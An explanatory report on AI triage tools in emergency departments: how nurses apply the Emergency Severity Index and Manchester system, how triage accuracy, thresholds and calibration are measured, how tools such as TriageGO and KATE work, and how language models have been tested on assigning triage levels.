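# AI triage in emergency departments: safety evidence, waiting times, transparency and accountability

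## Emergency triage, its errors and the AI tools offered for it

Triage is the first assessment of a patient on arrival at an emergency department. Within minutes, a nurse decides how soon the patient will see a doctor and in which part of the department. The decision matters most when there are more patients than beds, which is common. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports more than 143 million emergency visits in the United States in 2018 and describes crowding as a serious, long-standing problem. Hospitals are now adding software that suggests an urgency level to the nurse, questions the patient before the nurse does, or checks the nurse's choice afterward. Software that reorders a radiologist's queue of scans and telephone lines that advise callers whether to come in are also called triage, but they are separate subjects.

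### What the nurse does

The triage nurse has the patient's own account of the problem, a short history with current medications, and what the nurse can see or feel, such as skin color, effort of breathing, pulse and whether the patient follows the conversation. The nurse also has the patient's vital signs, which are heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen saturation. There are no laboratory results, scans or diagnosis yet, so triage is a forecast of how likely the patient is to get worse and what care they will need.

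The Emergency Nurses Association reports that 94% of US emergency departments structure that forecast with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which the association now owns. The emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised the index in 1998. It sorts patients into five acuity levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), through four decision points that the nurse works through in order. In one of the ESI handbook's practice cases, a 28-year-old woman arrives with pain across her abdomen. Her last period was eight weeks ago.

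- **Decision point A: does she need a lifesaving intervention immediately?** Examples are help with breathing, defibrillation, a blood transfusion or an emergency drug such as epinephrine. A yes means level 1. Nothing in her complaint calls for one, so the nurse goes on.
- **Decision point B: is this a high-risk situation?** Signs of a stroke, chest pain that suggests a heart attack, new confusion and suicidal intent all mean level 2. So can severe pain, but a high pain score does not settle the matter: a patient with a simple fracture and a score of 10 can wait with ice and painkillers, while one in a sickle cell crisis should not. If the nurse sees an ordinary stomach ache, the answer is no.
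- **Decision point C: how many kinds of resource will she need?** None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. The nurse counts types, so a blood count and a urine test together are one resource. Tablets and crutches count as none. Blood tests and an ultrasound scan would put this patient at level 3.
- **Decision point D: are the vital signs high-risk?** For adults the limits are a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. Her heart rate is 120, her breathing rate 22 and her blood pressure a low 92/50. The nurse raises her to level 2, because she may be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, one growing outside the womb.

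Vital signs outside the limits at the last step prompt the nurse to reconsider the level but do not change it automatically. In another of the handbook's cases, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3 because her other signs are normal. Nurses also use judgment earlier, at decision point B, where the handbook lists a possible ectopic pregnancy among the high-risk situations. In the earlier case, a nurse who connected the eight weeks with the pain would have reached level 2 sooner, while one who missed the connection and skipped the vital signs would have sent the patient to the waiting room at level 3. Nurses struggle with decision point B, where research cited by the Emergency Nurses Association puts their accuracy at about 43%.

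In the Manchester Triage System, which is common in Europe, the nurse picks a flowchart for the patient's complaint and looks for the specific indicators listed on it. A positive indicator sets the level, and each level carries a maximum wait. At the Italian hospital in *Comparing the National Early Warning Score and the Manchester Triage System* (2025), the limits run from 0 minutes for level 1 to 240 minutes for level 5. The ESI sets no time limits, and its three lower levels depend on expected resources. A nurse who assigns the wrong Manchester level therefore also sets the wrong maximum wait, while one who chooses wrongly between ESI levels 3 and 4 may only have misjudged which tests the doctor will order.

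### How to measure a triage decision

This example uses eight invented patients to define the measures that studies and vendors use. The serious outcome is admission to intensive care within a day, and triage levels 1 and 2 count as urgent. A tool has also estimated each patient's risk.

| Patient | Nurse's level | Tool's predicted risk | Intensive care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 80% | Yes |
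| Ben | 2 | 60% | Yes |
| Carl | 2 | 50% | No |
| Dora | 3 | 40% | Yes |
| Eve | 3 | 30% | No |
| Finn | 3 | 20% | No |
| Gus | 4 | 10% | No |
| Hana | 5 | 10% | No |

*Undertriage* means giving a patient a less urgent level than the condition warrants, as happened to Dora. *Overtriage* means giving a more urgent level than the condition warrants, as happened to Carl. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the serious outcome whom triage marked as urgent, here two of three, or 67%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without that outcome whom triage did not mark as urgent, here four of five, or 80%. How serious an error looks depends on the denominator. Dora is one of eight visits, an undertriage rate of 12.5%, but one of three patients who were in danger.

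A tool that produces a percentage needs a *threshold*, the predicted risk at which it recommends a more urgent level. With the threshold at 40%, the tool flags Ana, Ben, Carl and Dora, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 80%. At 55%, the same tool flags only Ana and Ben, so sensitivity drops to 67% and specificity rises to 100%. Somebody has to set the threshold, which means trading missed patients against false alarms.

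The *AUC* (area under the curve, also called the C statistic) measures how well a score ranks patients, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random patient with the outcome ranks above a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. The table holds 15 such pairs. The tool orders all of them correctly except Dora and Carl, so its AUC is 14/15, or 0.93. The nurse's levels score 12.5 out of 15, or 0.83. The whole gap comes from ties, because the tool gave Dora a different percentage from Eve and Finn, while the nurse gave all three level 3. The nurse got no pair wrong that the tool got right. Separating tied patients is useful, but a higher AUC for a tool than for a five-level scale does not by itself show that the tool spotted anything the nurse had misjudged.

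*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The eight predictions add up to 3.0 expected cases, and three occurred. Halving every prediction would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the expected total would fall to 1.5 cases and a 40% threshold would catch only Ana. In practice, checking calibration takes hundreds of patients or more.

### How often nurses get it wrong

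The largest study, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), examined 5,315,176 adult visits from 2016 to 2020 at 21 emergency departments run by the health system Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. There were too many charts to read individually, so a panel of emergency physicians and nurses wrote rules that a computer could apply to the records. The rules grade treatments by how critical they are and count the resources each patient used. A level-3 visit counts as undertriage if the patient later received a treatment from the two most critical grades, such as mechanical ventilation. A visit at level 2 or 3 counts as overtriage if the patient used fewer than two resources. Pairs of clinicians reviewed 200 charts without seeing the computer's classifications and agreed with them in 96% of cases.

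By these rules, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, with 3.3% undertriaged and 28.9% overtriaged. Sensitivity for patients who needed critical treatment was 65.9%, and specificity was 83.4%. The undertriage rate was low despite the low sensitivity because few visits involve a critical illness. Nurses placed a third of those visits at levels 3 to 5, including stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs (level 4) and patients with septic shock (level 3).

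The widely repeated "one in three" figure makes triage sound more dangerous than the study found. Sax and colleagues also counted what they called meaningful errors, which for overtriage meant patients at level 2 or 3 who used no resources. There were 57,794 meaningful undertriage visits and 373,958 meaningful overtriage visits, together about 8% of all visits. Roughly a fifth of the meaningful undertriage visits involved concentrated dextrose for low blood sugar, and more than half of those patients were taking insulin or a related diabetes drug. A simple flag on the medication list might catch many of them without any AI. The nurses used version 4 of the ESI, so the Kaiser results may not apply to version 5, which appeared in 2023.

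Other researchers find higher sensitivity when they look only at death and intensive care. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients and found a sensitivity of about 82% for either outcome. Specificity was 71% for death and 82% for intensive care. Triage still missed nearly one in five critically ill patients, and sensitivity in individual studies ranged from 46% to 100%.

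The newest large figures cover 418,025 visits to one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019, analyzed by Nguyen (2026) in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*. Of the visits that ended in death or led to intensive care within 24 hours, nurses had put 12.4% at levels 3 to 5. The AUC was 0.818 for patients aged 18 to 64 and 0.754 for those aged 80 and over. Nurses did not miss a larger share of the critically ill among the oldest patients, because they placed more than half of that age group at level 1 or 2. But the oldest patients at level 3 had about three and a half times the risk of younger adults at the same level, which is a failure of calibration. The Manchester system performs in a similar range. Gräff, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System*, followed 355,135 patients at one German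 hospital and found a yearly AUC for intensive care between 0.831 and 0.862.

Nurses also differ from one another. Researchers measure their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* (2015), 69 nurses at four Swiss hospitals read the same 30 written cases, and their agreement was 0.78. Real patients may be harder to triage consistently. In *Inter-rater agreement of the triagesystem RETTS-HEV*, Nissen, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2013) had two nurses assess each of 146 arriving patients at the same time without conferring. Agreement was 0.60, but these nurses used a Danish triage scale and had no training beforehand.

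Nurses can agree with one another and still be wrong. JournalFeed's *ESI – Every Score Inaccurate* summarizes a test in which 87 nurses from three countries triaged 25 standard written cases. They matched the official answer 59% of the time, and only 44% of the time in the most urgent cases. Undertriage (27.6%) was about twice as common as overtriage (13.2%), whereas at Kaiser overtriage was almost nine times as common as undertriage. At least part of this reversal comes from how errors were defined, since the written cases have an official answer and the Kaiser rules are based on what doctors did afterward.

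How much undertriage delays care depends on what else the department does. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 Kaiser patients with a brain hemorrhage, a torn aorta or a major heart attack, and judged that nurses had undertriaged 36.7% of them. For undertriaged patients with a torn aorta, the order for a chest scan came after 46 minutes instead of 37, and the order for a drug to slow the heart after 48 instead of 31. For those with a brain hemorrhage, the order for blood-pressure medication came 33 minutes later, but the head scan was delayed by only 2.4 minutes. For heart attacks, undertriage made no practical difference. Nurses in these departments follow a protocol for a rapid electrocardiogram whenever they suspect a heart attack, and the tracing reveals it whatever the triage level.

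### Why there is no perfect answer key

All of these rates assume a correct triage level to compare with. The urgency of a case is the harm that waiting would have done, but nobody can observe that harm once the department treats the patient, so researchers use substitutes. In *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (2019), a review of 33 triage systems, 47 studies used hospital admission as the reference standard, 27 used length of stay, 13 intensive care, 12 death in the department and 9 expert opinion. Wandl and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted standard exists.

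Each substitute measure misclassifies some patients. A person with a severe allergic reaction needs epinephrine at once but may go home the same day, so a study that counts admissions or deaths would record a correct level 1 as an error. Resource counts are partly circular, because the level a nurse assigns can influence how many tests a doctor orders. The Kaiser rules mislabeled some patients whose heart attacks ambulance crews had already diagnosed. Nurses rightly put these patients at level 1, but some went through to the catheterization laboratory without treatment in the department, and the rules labeled them overtriaged. In the 2025 study, Sax and colleagues read a sample of charts and agreed with fewer than half of the overtriage labels.

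How a study defines overtriage can strongly affect the rate it reports, as children's mental-health visits show. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) classed 57% of 74,564 such visits as overtriage and 8% as undertriage. Its rules treat level 2 as too urgent if the child is fully alert, has stable vital signs and little pain, and receives no emergency drugs. However, the ESI handbook instructs nurses to put suicidal patients at level 2. The study therefore counts it as overtriage when a nurse follows the handbook and puts a calm but suicidal teenager at level 2.

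Combining several outcomes helps measure urgency. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*, a study of almost 300,000 visits, used a three-category standard that an expert panel built from multiple signs of urgency, though the researchers still describe it as a proxy. Anyone comparing two products therefore needs to know which outcome each vendor used. A tool that scores well against the triage levels nurses assigned has learned to match their decisions, including the wrong ones.

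### Three kinds of tool

*Risk-prediction tools* are statistical models that estimate the chance of outcomes such as intensive care and convert it into an acuity level. They usually run after the nurse enters the complaint and vital signs but before the nurse assigns a level. Some run later, as a check on the nurse's decision. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage* (Souza, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean system, built with data from 151 departments, that predicts whether the level a nurse has assigned will need revision.

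*Symptom-question engines* assess patients before the nurse does. The patient answers a branching series of questions on a phone or kiosk, and the engine returns a triage level. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (2026) compared an app modeled on the Manchester system with emergency physicians, who then assessed the same stable, walk-in adults without seeing the app's answer. The researchers caution that one physician's assessment is not an error-free standard. More evidence comes from primary care, where patients are generally less ill. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026) reports undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2% and overtriage rates from 8% to 29% across studies. The 2% figure may partly reflect a narrow definition that counted only potentially harmful errors. None of the studies reported a serious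 adverse event attributable to the tools.

*Language models* are AI systems trained on text. In triage, they take a description of the patient and produce a written answer. The description can be the nurse's note or a transcript of the conversation at the triage desk, so these models can work alongside the nurse or take over the questioning. They are the newest type of tool in this research. Only two of the 19 studies that Souza and colleagues reviewed tested one.

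Hospitals want these tools chiefly because so many patients are triaged to level 3, the middle level. ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, puts the share at 50 to 70 percent. These patients face long waits and an uncertain course, and a tool that could identify the few in danger would address the failure that the Kaiser study measured. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) lists two other hoped-for benefits, lighter workloads and more consistent decisions between nurses.

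Critics object that most of the evidence comes from old records at single hospitals, that staff often cannot see why a tool assigned a given triage level, and that it is unsettled who is responsible for a harmful recommendation. There is also little research on the people who would use the tools. Kim and colleagues found only eight studies that met their criteria, with limited involvement of nurses. Souza and colleagues report that machine-learning models consistently predicted outcomes better than traditional scales, but they judge many current tools too unreliable for safe large-scale use, partly because few have been tested outside the setting where they were developed.

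## How risk-prediction tools turn a patient's data into a triage level

A risk-prediction tool estimates a patient's risk from the records of past patients. Converting that estimate into an acuity level requires thresholds, which depend on how many false alarms a hospital will accept to avoid missing one critically ill patient, a choice that can't be derived from those records. Anyone judging such a tool therefore needs to know what its developers trained it to predict and where they set its thresholds.

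### TriageGO, from data entry to recommendation

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TriageGO under the name e-triage. Their emergency department has used it in place of the ESI since 2017, according to Hinson (2023), one of the developers. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022) reported that the diagnostics company Beckman Coulter had bought it by late 2022. The main accounts of how it works come from people with a stake in it. Hinson, his colleague Scott Levin and the university are entitled to royalties, according to a disclosure in ACEP Now.

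Irene, an invented patient, is 82 and arrives by ambulance, short of breath. The nurse records her complaint and vital signs, as for the ESI. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs: age, sex, mode of arrival, chief complaint, active medical problems and five vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure). The list of medical problems matters because a triage nurse rarely has time to read a patient's history. The inputs don't include gray skin or a struggle to finish a sentence. In *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017), the triage coordinator at Johns Hopkins describes patients who looked like a solid level 4 on the computer but plainly sicker in person.

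From these inputs the software estimates three probabilities:

- critical care, meaning admission to intensive care or death in the hospital
- emergency surgery, meaning any operation in a dedicated operating room within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next
- admission to the hospital.

In *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes*, Levin, Toerper and colleagues (2018) tested a random forest version of the tool on 172,726 past visits. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each built from a random sample of past patients. Each tree sorts a new patient through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above some value, and the forest averages the trees' results.

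The tool then uses thresholds to convert the probabilities into a triage level. Suppose Irene has a 16% chance of needing critical care, a 1% chance of needing emergency surgery and a 70% chance of being admitted. If the hospital's threshold for level 2 is a 10% risk of critical care, the tool recommends level 2. If her risk of critical care were 4% and her risk of surgery were also below its threshold, the probability of admission would decide between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and an explanation within seconds, then assigns the level. At Johns Hopkins in 2017, nurses overrode the tool for about 15% of patients and recorded why.

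TriageGO's levels are numbered like ESI levels but defined somewhat differently. The ESI separates levels 3 to 5 by how many resources a patient is expected to need, while TriageGO uses the patient's chance of admission. If a hospital compares its share of level-3 patients before and after installing TriageGO, the difference will partly reflect the change in definition.

The developers also build a separate model for each hospital, because the same fact can mean different things in different places. In the 2017 article, Levin said that patients who arrive by ambulance at Howard County General Hospital are usually sicker than other patients there, whereas some people take an ambulance to Johns Hopkins, in the middle of Baltimore, to get a meal. Training each model locally accounts for such differences, but it also means that a published result for TriageGO describes a different model from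 the one the next hospital will receive.

Not every tool converts risks into a triage level. Kaiser Permanente, whose nurses Sax and colleagues studied, has been developing a system from more than six million visits to predict critical illness, admission and suitability for fast-track care. *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a plan to show nurses the predicted risks themselves. Each nurse would then have to weigh missed cases against false alarms, and different nurses may strike that balance differently.

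### How the explanation is calculated

TriageGO explains each recommendation with *Shapley values*, translated into plain language. A Shapley value is one input's share of the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and its average prediction. The idea comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee adapted it into SHAP, a method now common in medical software, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

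The arithmetic is easier to follow in a model with only two inputs, age and oxygen saturation. The average patient has a 2% risk of critical care. The model estimates Irene's risk at 4% from her age alone, 8% from her oxygen saturation alone, and 16% from both. If age comes first, it adds 2 percentage points and oxygen adds 12. If oxygen comes first, it adds 6 points and age adds 8. Averaging over the two orders gives age 5 points and oxygen 9, which together make up the 14 points between the average of 2% and Irene's 16%.

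With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and f(S) is the model's expected prediction when only those inputs are available. The second bracket is the change in the expected prediction when i is added to S. The sum runs over every such set, and the first bracket weights each set by how often exactly those inputs come before i when all the inputs are put in random order. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way to divide up the prediction that satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when its effect grows.

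These properties describe the model, not the patient. A wrong prediction comes with an explanation as tidy as a correct one, and an input's share of the predicted risk does not measure its causal effect. Arriving by ambulance may add three points to a patient's predicted risk, but walking in would not have made the patient safer. The calculation is also approximate. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software takes shortcuts. A common one assumes that the inputs are unrelated, although fever raises the heart rate and older patients have longer problem lists. The shortcut can therefore use combinations that hardly exist, such as an 82-year-old's medical history in a 20-year-old, and may misstate how much of the risk belongs to each input. The discussion of how work is divided between nurse and tool covers whether such explanations improve nurses' decisions.

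### KATE, a tool trained on triage levels

KATE, made by the company Mednition, predicts the ESI level directly. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, built it from 147,052 visits to two US hospitals. It uses much the same information as TriageGO, but also uses free text. The software splits the nurse's note into phrases and matches them against a medical dictionary, so that "chest pain," "denies chest pain" and "history of myocardial infarction" become three different inputs. The developers also designed other inputs, including how long the symptoms have lasted, how many vital signs are in a risky range and whether the note mentions a high-risk condition named in the ESI handbook. A method called XGBoost then builds decision trees one after another, each focused on the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

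Correct answers for training were hard to obtain because the recorded triage levels included nurses' errors. To find those errors, the developers split the records into five parts and predicted the levels in each part with a model trained on the other four. Three emergency clinicians reviewed 19,652 visits on which the model and the nurse disagreed, and changed the nurse's level in 59% of them. This figure covers only disputed cases, so it is not the nurses' overall error rate. The clinicians did not review about 87% of the records, and any mistake that both the nurse and the model made stayed in the training data.

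Correcting even this fraction raised accuracy on a separate test by almost 7% overall and by 17% among level-2 patients. The test used 729 randomly chosen visits for which clinicians had agreed on the right level from the notes alone. KATE matched the clinicians' answer in 75.9% of cases, while the nurses matched it in 59.8%. Among the 145 patients who belonged at level 2, KATE got 80% right and the nurses got 41% right.

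The gap is large, and the sample is big enough to rule out chance at level 2, though not at level 1, which had five patients. But the study's own clinical team both relabeled the training records and set the answers for the test, so part of KATE's advantage may be that it had learned how this team reads the handbook. The team also dropped 71 of the 800 visits drawn because the notes were too thin or the reviewers could not agree, and a tool might well struggle on such visits. A nurse who chose the right level based on how a patient looked, but did not write that down, could be marked wrong. Mednition paid for the study and employed or contracted all but one of its authors.

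KATE checks the nurse's decision. At Inspira Health, a US hospital group, it notifies the nurse when the assigned ESI level does not fit the patient's documented risk, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

### What each training target gets wrong

Expert review removes some of the errors in nurses' triage levels, but experts disagree too. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at the university hospital in Lille in which three senior emergency physicians independently assigned levels to 657 recorded triage interviews. They disagreed on 155 (23.6%) and settled those by discussion and majority vote. Such disagreement limits how reliable a model trained on the panel's levels can be.

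Expert labels are also expensive, which keeps datasets small. Only four of the Lille patients were in the most urgent level, too few for a model to learn from. The best model there agreed with the experts in 90% of cases, but the researchers report perfect accuracy on the patients used for training and only about 50% on the rest. Four-fifths of the patients were in the training group, and an average of 100% and 50% weighted by group size is 90%, so the overall figure may well include patients the model was trained on. A more useful measure for any tool of this kind is its accuracy on patients not used to train it.

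Training a tool on outcomes avoids the labeling work, because hospitals record every death, operation and admission, and a developer can use the records of hundreds of thousands of visits. Outcomes can also reveal mistakes that nurses make consistently, which a tool trained to copy them would repeat. In their 2018 study, Levin and colleagues set the thresholds so that e-triage put as many patients at each level as the nurses had. The tool moved 14,326 patients whom nurses had placed at level 3 to a more urgent level. Of these, 6.2% went on to need critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of level-3 patients generally. Since the totals at each level were fixed, about as many patients had to move down out of levels 1 and 2. A hospital repeating the comparison should follow up those patients just as carefully.

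A tool trained on patient outcomes can underestimate the risk of conditions that a department treats well, because treatment changes the outcomes. Ivanov and colleagues name severe allergic reactions, low blood sugar and opioid overdoses as emergencies that such a tool may miss. If most overdose patients recover after a dose of naloxone, the antidote, the training data contain many overdoses but few admissions to intensive care, and the model gives the next such patient a low risk. That prediction is accurate only if the patient gets the antidote at once, and a low triage level could delay it. A hospital can guard against this by listing the presentations that go straight to level 1 or 2 whatever the tool predicts, and by asking the vendor for separate results on those presentations.

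Outcomes also depend partly on local circumstances, not just on how urgently the patient needed a doctor. One hospital admits nearly everyone with chest pain overnight, while another repeats the blood test after a few hours and sends most of them home. An intensive care unit with empty beds accepts patients whom a full one would leave on a ward. Doctors admit some frail patients because nobody can look after them at home. Training a separate model for each hospital makes the predictions fit local practice, but it also builds that practice into the triage level. Admission is the outcome most affected by these differences, and TriageGO uses it to separate levels 3, 4 and 5. Ivanov and colleagues object that admission is also a poor guide to the number of tests and treatments a patient will need.

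The two approaches may differ less in practice than in principle, because good labels evidently carry much of the same information as outcomes. Among patients in the KATE test whom the hospital later admitted, nurses had put 36% at level 1 or 2, expert reviewers 62% and KATE 60%, although KATE was not trained on admissions.

### Where to put the threshold

Ivanov and colleagues also criticize outcome-trained tools for converting risks into levels with thresholds chosen ad hoc. There is a principled way to choose one. Let p be the patient's risk of a critical outcome, C_fn the cost of missing a critical patient (a false negative) and C_fp the cost of treating a non-critical patient as urgent (a false positive). Costs here include harm to patients as well as money. Giving a less urgent level does harm only if the patient is critical, so its expected cost is p × C_fn. Giving an urgent level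 wastes effort only if the patient is not critical, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. The urgent level is the better choice when

p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

and rearranging gives

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/31, or about 3.2%. By that standard, the patients whom e-triage moved up in 2018 were on average worth moving, because their average risk was 6.2%. The average level-3 patient, at 1.7%, was not. The same rule also gives the ratio that a threshold implies. The 10% threshold in Irene's case implies that a miss is only nine times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital can ask a vendor for its thresholds, work out the ratios they imply and ask its own clinicians whether they agree.

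In an illustrative set of 10,000 visits, 200 involve a critical patient. A tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%, and a manager proposes lowering its threshold, which would raise sensitivity to 85% and reduce specificity to 74%. The last two columns add up the misses and false alarms, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Setting | Critical patients found | Missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss counts 30 | Total cost if a miss counts 50 |
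|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 78% specificity | 160 | 40 | 2,156 | 3,356 | 4,156 |
| 85% sensitivity, 74% specificity | 170 | 30 | 2,548 | 3,448 | 4,048 |

The change finds 10 more critical patients and adds 392 false alarms, or about 39 for each patient found. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the lower threshold does more harm than good, but at 50 times it is worthwhile. Applying the risk rule to the 30-times case leads to the same conclusion. Of the 402 additional patients marked urgent, 10 are critical, so their average risk is 2.5%, which is below the 3.2% threshold. Sensitivity rises by five points and specificity falls by only four, but a point of specificity represents 98 patients here, compared with 2 for a point of sensitivity.

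The figure of 30 is a judgment about how many stable patients a department would move up the queue to keep one critically ill patient out of the waiting room, and no study can supply it. The effect of a false alarm also depends on how crowded the department is. In a department with 200 visits a day, the lower threshold would send about eight more patients a day to the urgent area. On a quiet morning they would take beds that nobody else needed, but on a crowded evening each of them would delay someone, possibly a critical patient whom the nurse had identified correctly. A fixed threshold does not adjust for crowding, which is a reason to test it against the department's busiest hours.

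### Why the AUC cannot make the choice

Vendors often cite the AUC first, and the published figures are good. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adults and found an AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. But the AUC does not set a threshold or account for the consequences of errors.

Two tools with the same AUC can produce very different numbers of missed patients and false alarms. For example, a tool that gives only a yes or a no has an AUC of 0.80 if its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 65%, or if these figures are reversed. In the 10,000 visits above, the more sensitive tool misses 10 critical patients and raises 3,430 false alarms, while the more specific one misses 70 and raises 490. The more sensitive tool is the better choice only for a hospital that considers a miss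 more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

Ashour and El-Banna caution that the AUC does not establish that AI triage is better at the thresholds hospitals would use. In the scenarios they used to estimate the difference, AI triage misses 12 to 38 fewer critical patients per 10,000 visits but raises 45 to 120 more false alarms. That is far fewer false alarms for each additional patient found than the 39 in the example above, because the scenarios replace conventional triage with a tool that ranks patients better, while the example only moves the threshold of a tool already in place. However, the scenarios are based on assumed thresholds and numbers of critical patients, not on results from hospitals that made the change.

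Asking for a *decision curve* is more useful. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) used this method, among others, to compare machine-learning models with the ESI. The method divides the number of false alarms by the number considered as bad as one missed critical patient, then subtracts the result from the number of critical patients found. In the example, 30 false alarms are considered as bad as one missed patient, so the original setting scores 160 − 2,156/30, or about 88, and the lower threshold scores 85. The curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds, so hospitals that weigh errors differently can each find their own result.

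All of this assumes that about 3.2% of patients with a predicted risk of 3.2% actually have the outcome. If a tool doubles every risk, a threshold of 3.2% takes effect at a true risk of 1.6%, and the hospital is acting as though a miss were 61 times as bad as a false alarm. If the tool halves every risk, the threshold takes effect at 6.5% and the ratio drops to 14.5. Neither error would change the AUC. A model can easily be poorly calibrated when it was trained elsewhere, or when the hospital's admission practice has changed since training. Ashour and El-Banna found that studies of these models often report calibration poorly or incompletely, so a hospital may have to measure it on its own patients before it can interpret any threshold.

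A department can set the threshold by capacity, for example by marking the riskiest 20% of patients as urgent. This avoids part of the problem, because doubling every prediction would leave the same patients in that 20%. But it does not help when the error is larger for some patients than for others. If a tool understates risk only in the very old, they rank too low, and younger patients at lower risk take their places.

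## How language models assign triage levels, and how well

A language model writes an answer, such as "ESI level 2," usually with reasons, whereas a risk-prediction tool produces a percentage that a hospital can check against its own records and compare with a threshold. Language models normally have no threshold to adjust, so the balance between undertriage and overtriage depends on the model's training, its instructions and the information it receives. In one Hong Kong test, a model matched expert nurses on 54% of patients when given a plain instruction, and on 80% when given guidelines and past cases to consult. Most such tests used notes that a nurse had already finished. Models did much worse in a study where they had to follow the conversation between nurse and patient.

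### Four designs

The simplest design is a prompt with an instruction followed by a description of the patient. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. They asked the models to apply the ESI and return a triage level, a clinic and whether to admit the patient. The prompt did not include the ESI's steps, so the models had to rely on their training.

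A stepwise prompt spells out the triage algorithm. For the 28-year-old with abdominal pain in the ESI handbook, it would take the model through the four decision points one at a time. A separate question would cover her heart rate of 120, so the model would be less likely to overlook it. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) included a prompt of this type in a German comparison.

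A third design, *retrieval-augmented generation*, looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, built such a system, MECR-RAG, for a public hospital in Hong Kong. It uses DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, and takes about a minute per patient:

1. The model condenses the nurse's note into a short summary.
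2. It picks up to two sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines, favoring life-threatening conditions and abnormal vital signs.
3. It predicts which specialty will treat the patient.
4. The software searches 3,000 past visits for the most similar cases in the same age group and specialty.
5. The model makes three provisional recommendations, based on the definitions of the triage levels, the guideline sections and the past cases. It then reconciles them into one level, with an explanation and a confidence label of high, medium or low.

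The fourth design adapts a small model to a hospital's own records. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, started with Qwen2.5-7B, a freely available model from September 2024. It is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so patient data need not leave the building. The model turned 117,247 records from a children's hospital into short summaries. The researchers then trained it to predict the triage level the nurse had assigned to each child. They also used 245 practice cases from the ESI handbook.

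### Agreement with clinicians

Most of these studies report *quadratic weighted kappa*, which measures how closely two sets of triage levels agree. The calculation squares the difference between the model's level and the clinician's for each patient, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. It then compares the average with the average that would result from shuffling the model's answers randomly among the patients:

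κ = 1 − (observed average squared difference) / (average squared difference after shuffling)

If the observed average is 0.5 and the shuffled average is 1.25, kappa is 1 − 0.5/1.25, or 0.6. Kappa penalizes undertriage and overtriage equally, so it cannot show whether a model undertriages or overtriages. It also depends on the mix of patients, which makes scores from different hospitals hard to compare.

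| Study | Models | Patients | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nedos and colleagues | Seven models from 2025, plain prompt | 39,375 in Thessaloniki, all ages | Level assigned by an emergency physician | Kappa 0.18 to 0.47 |
| Benning and colleagues | 16 models, not named in the abstract | 16,107 adult walk-ins in Germany | Level assigned by a nurse | Kappa 0.18 to 0.75 |
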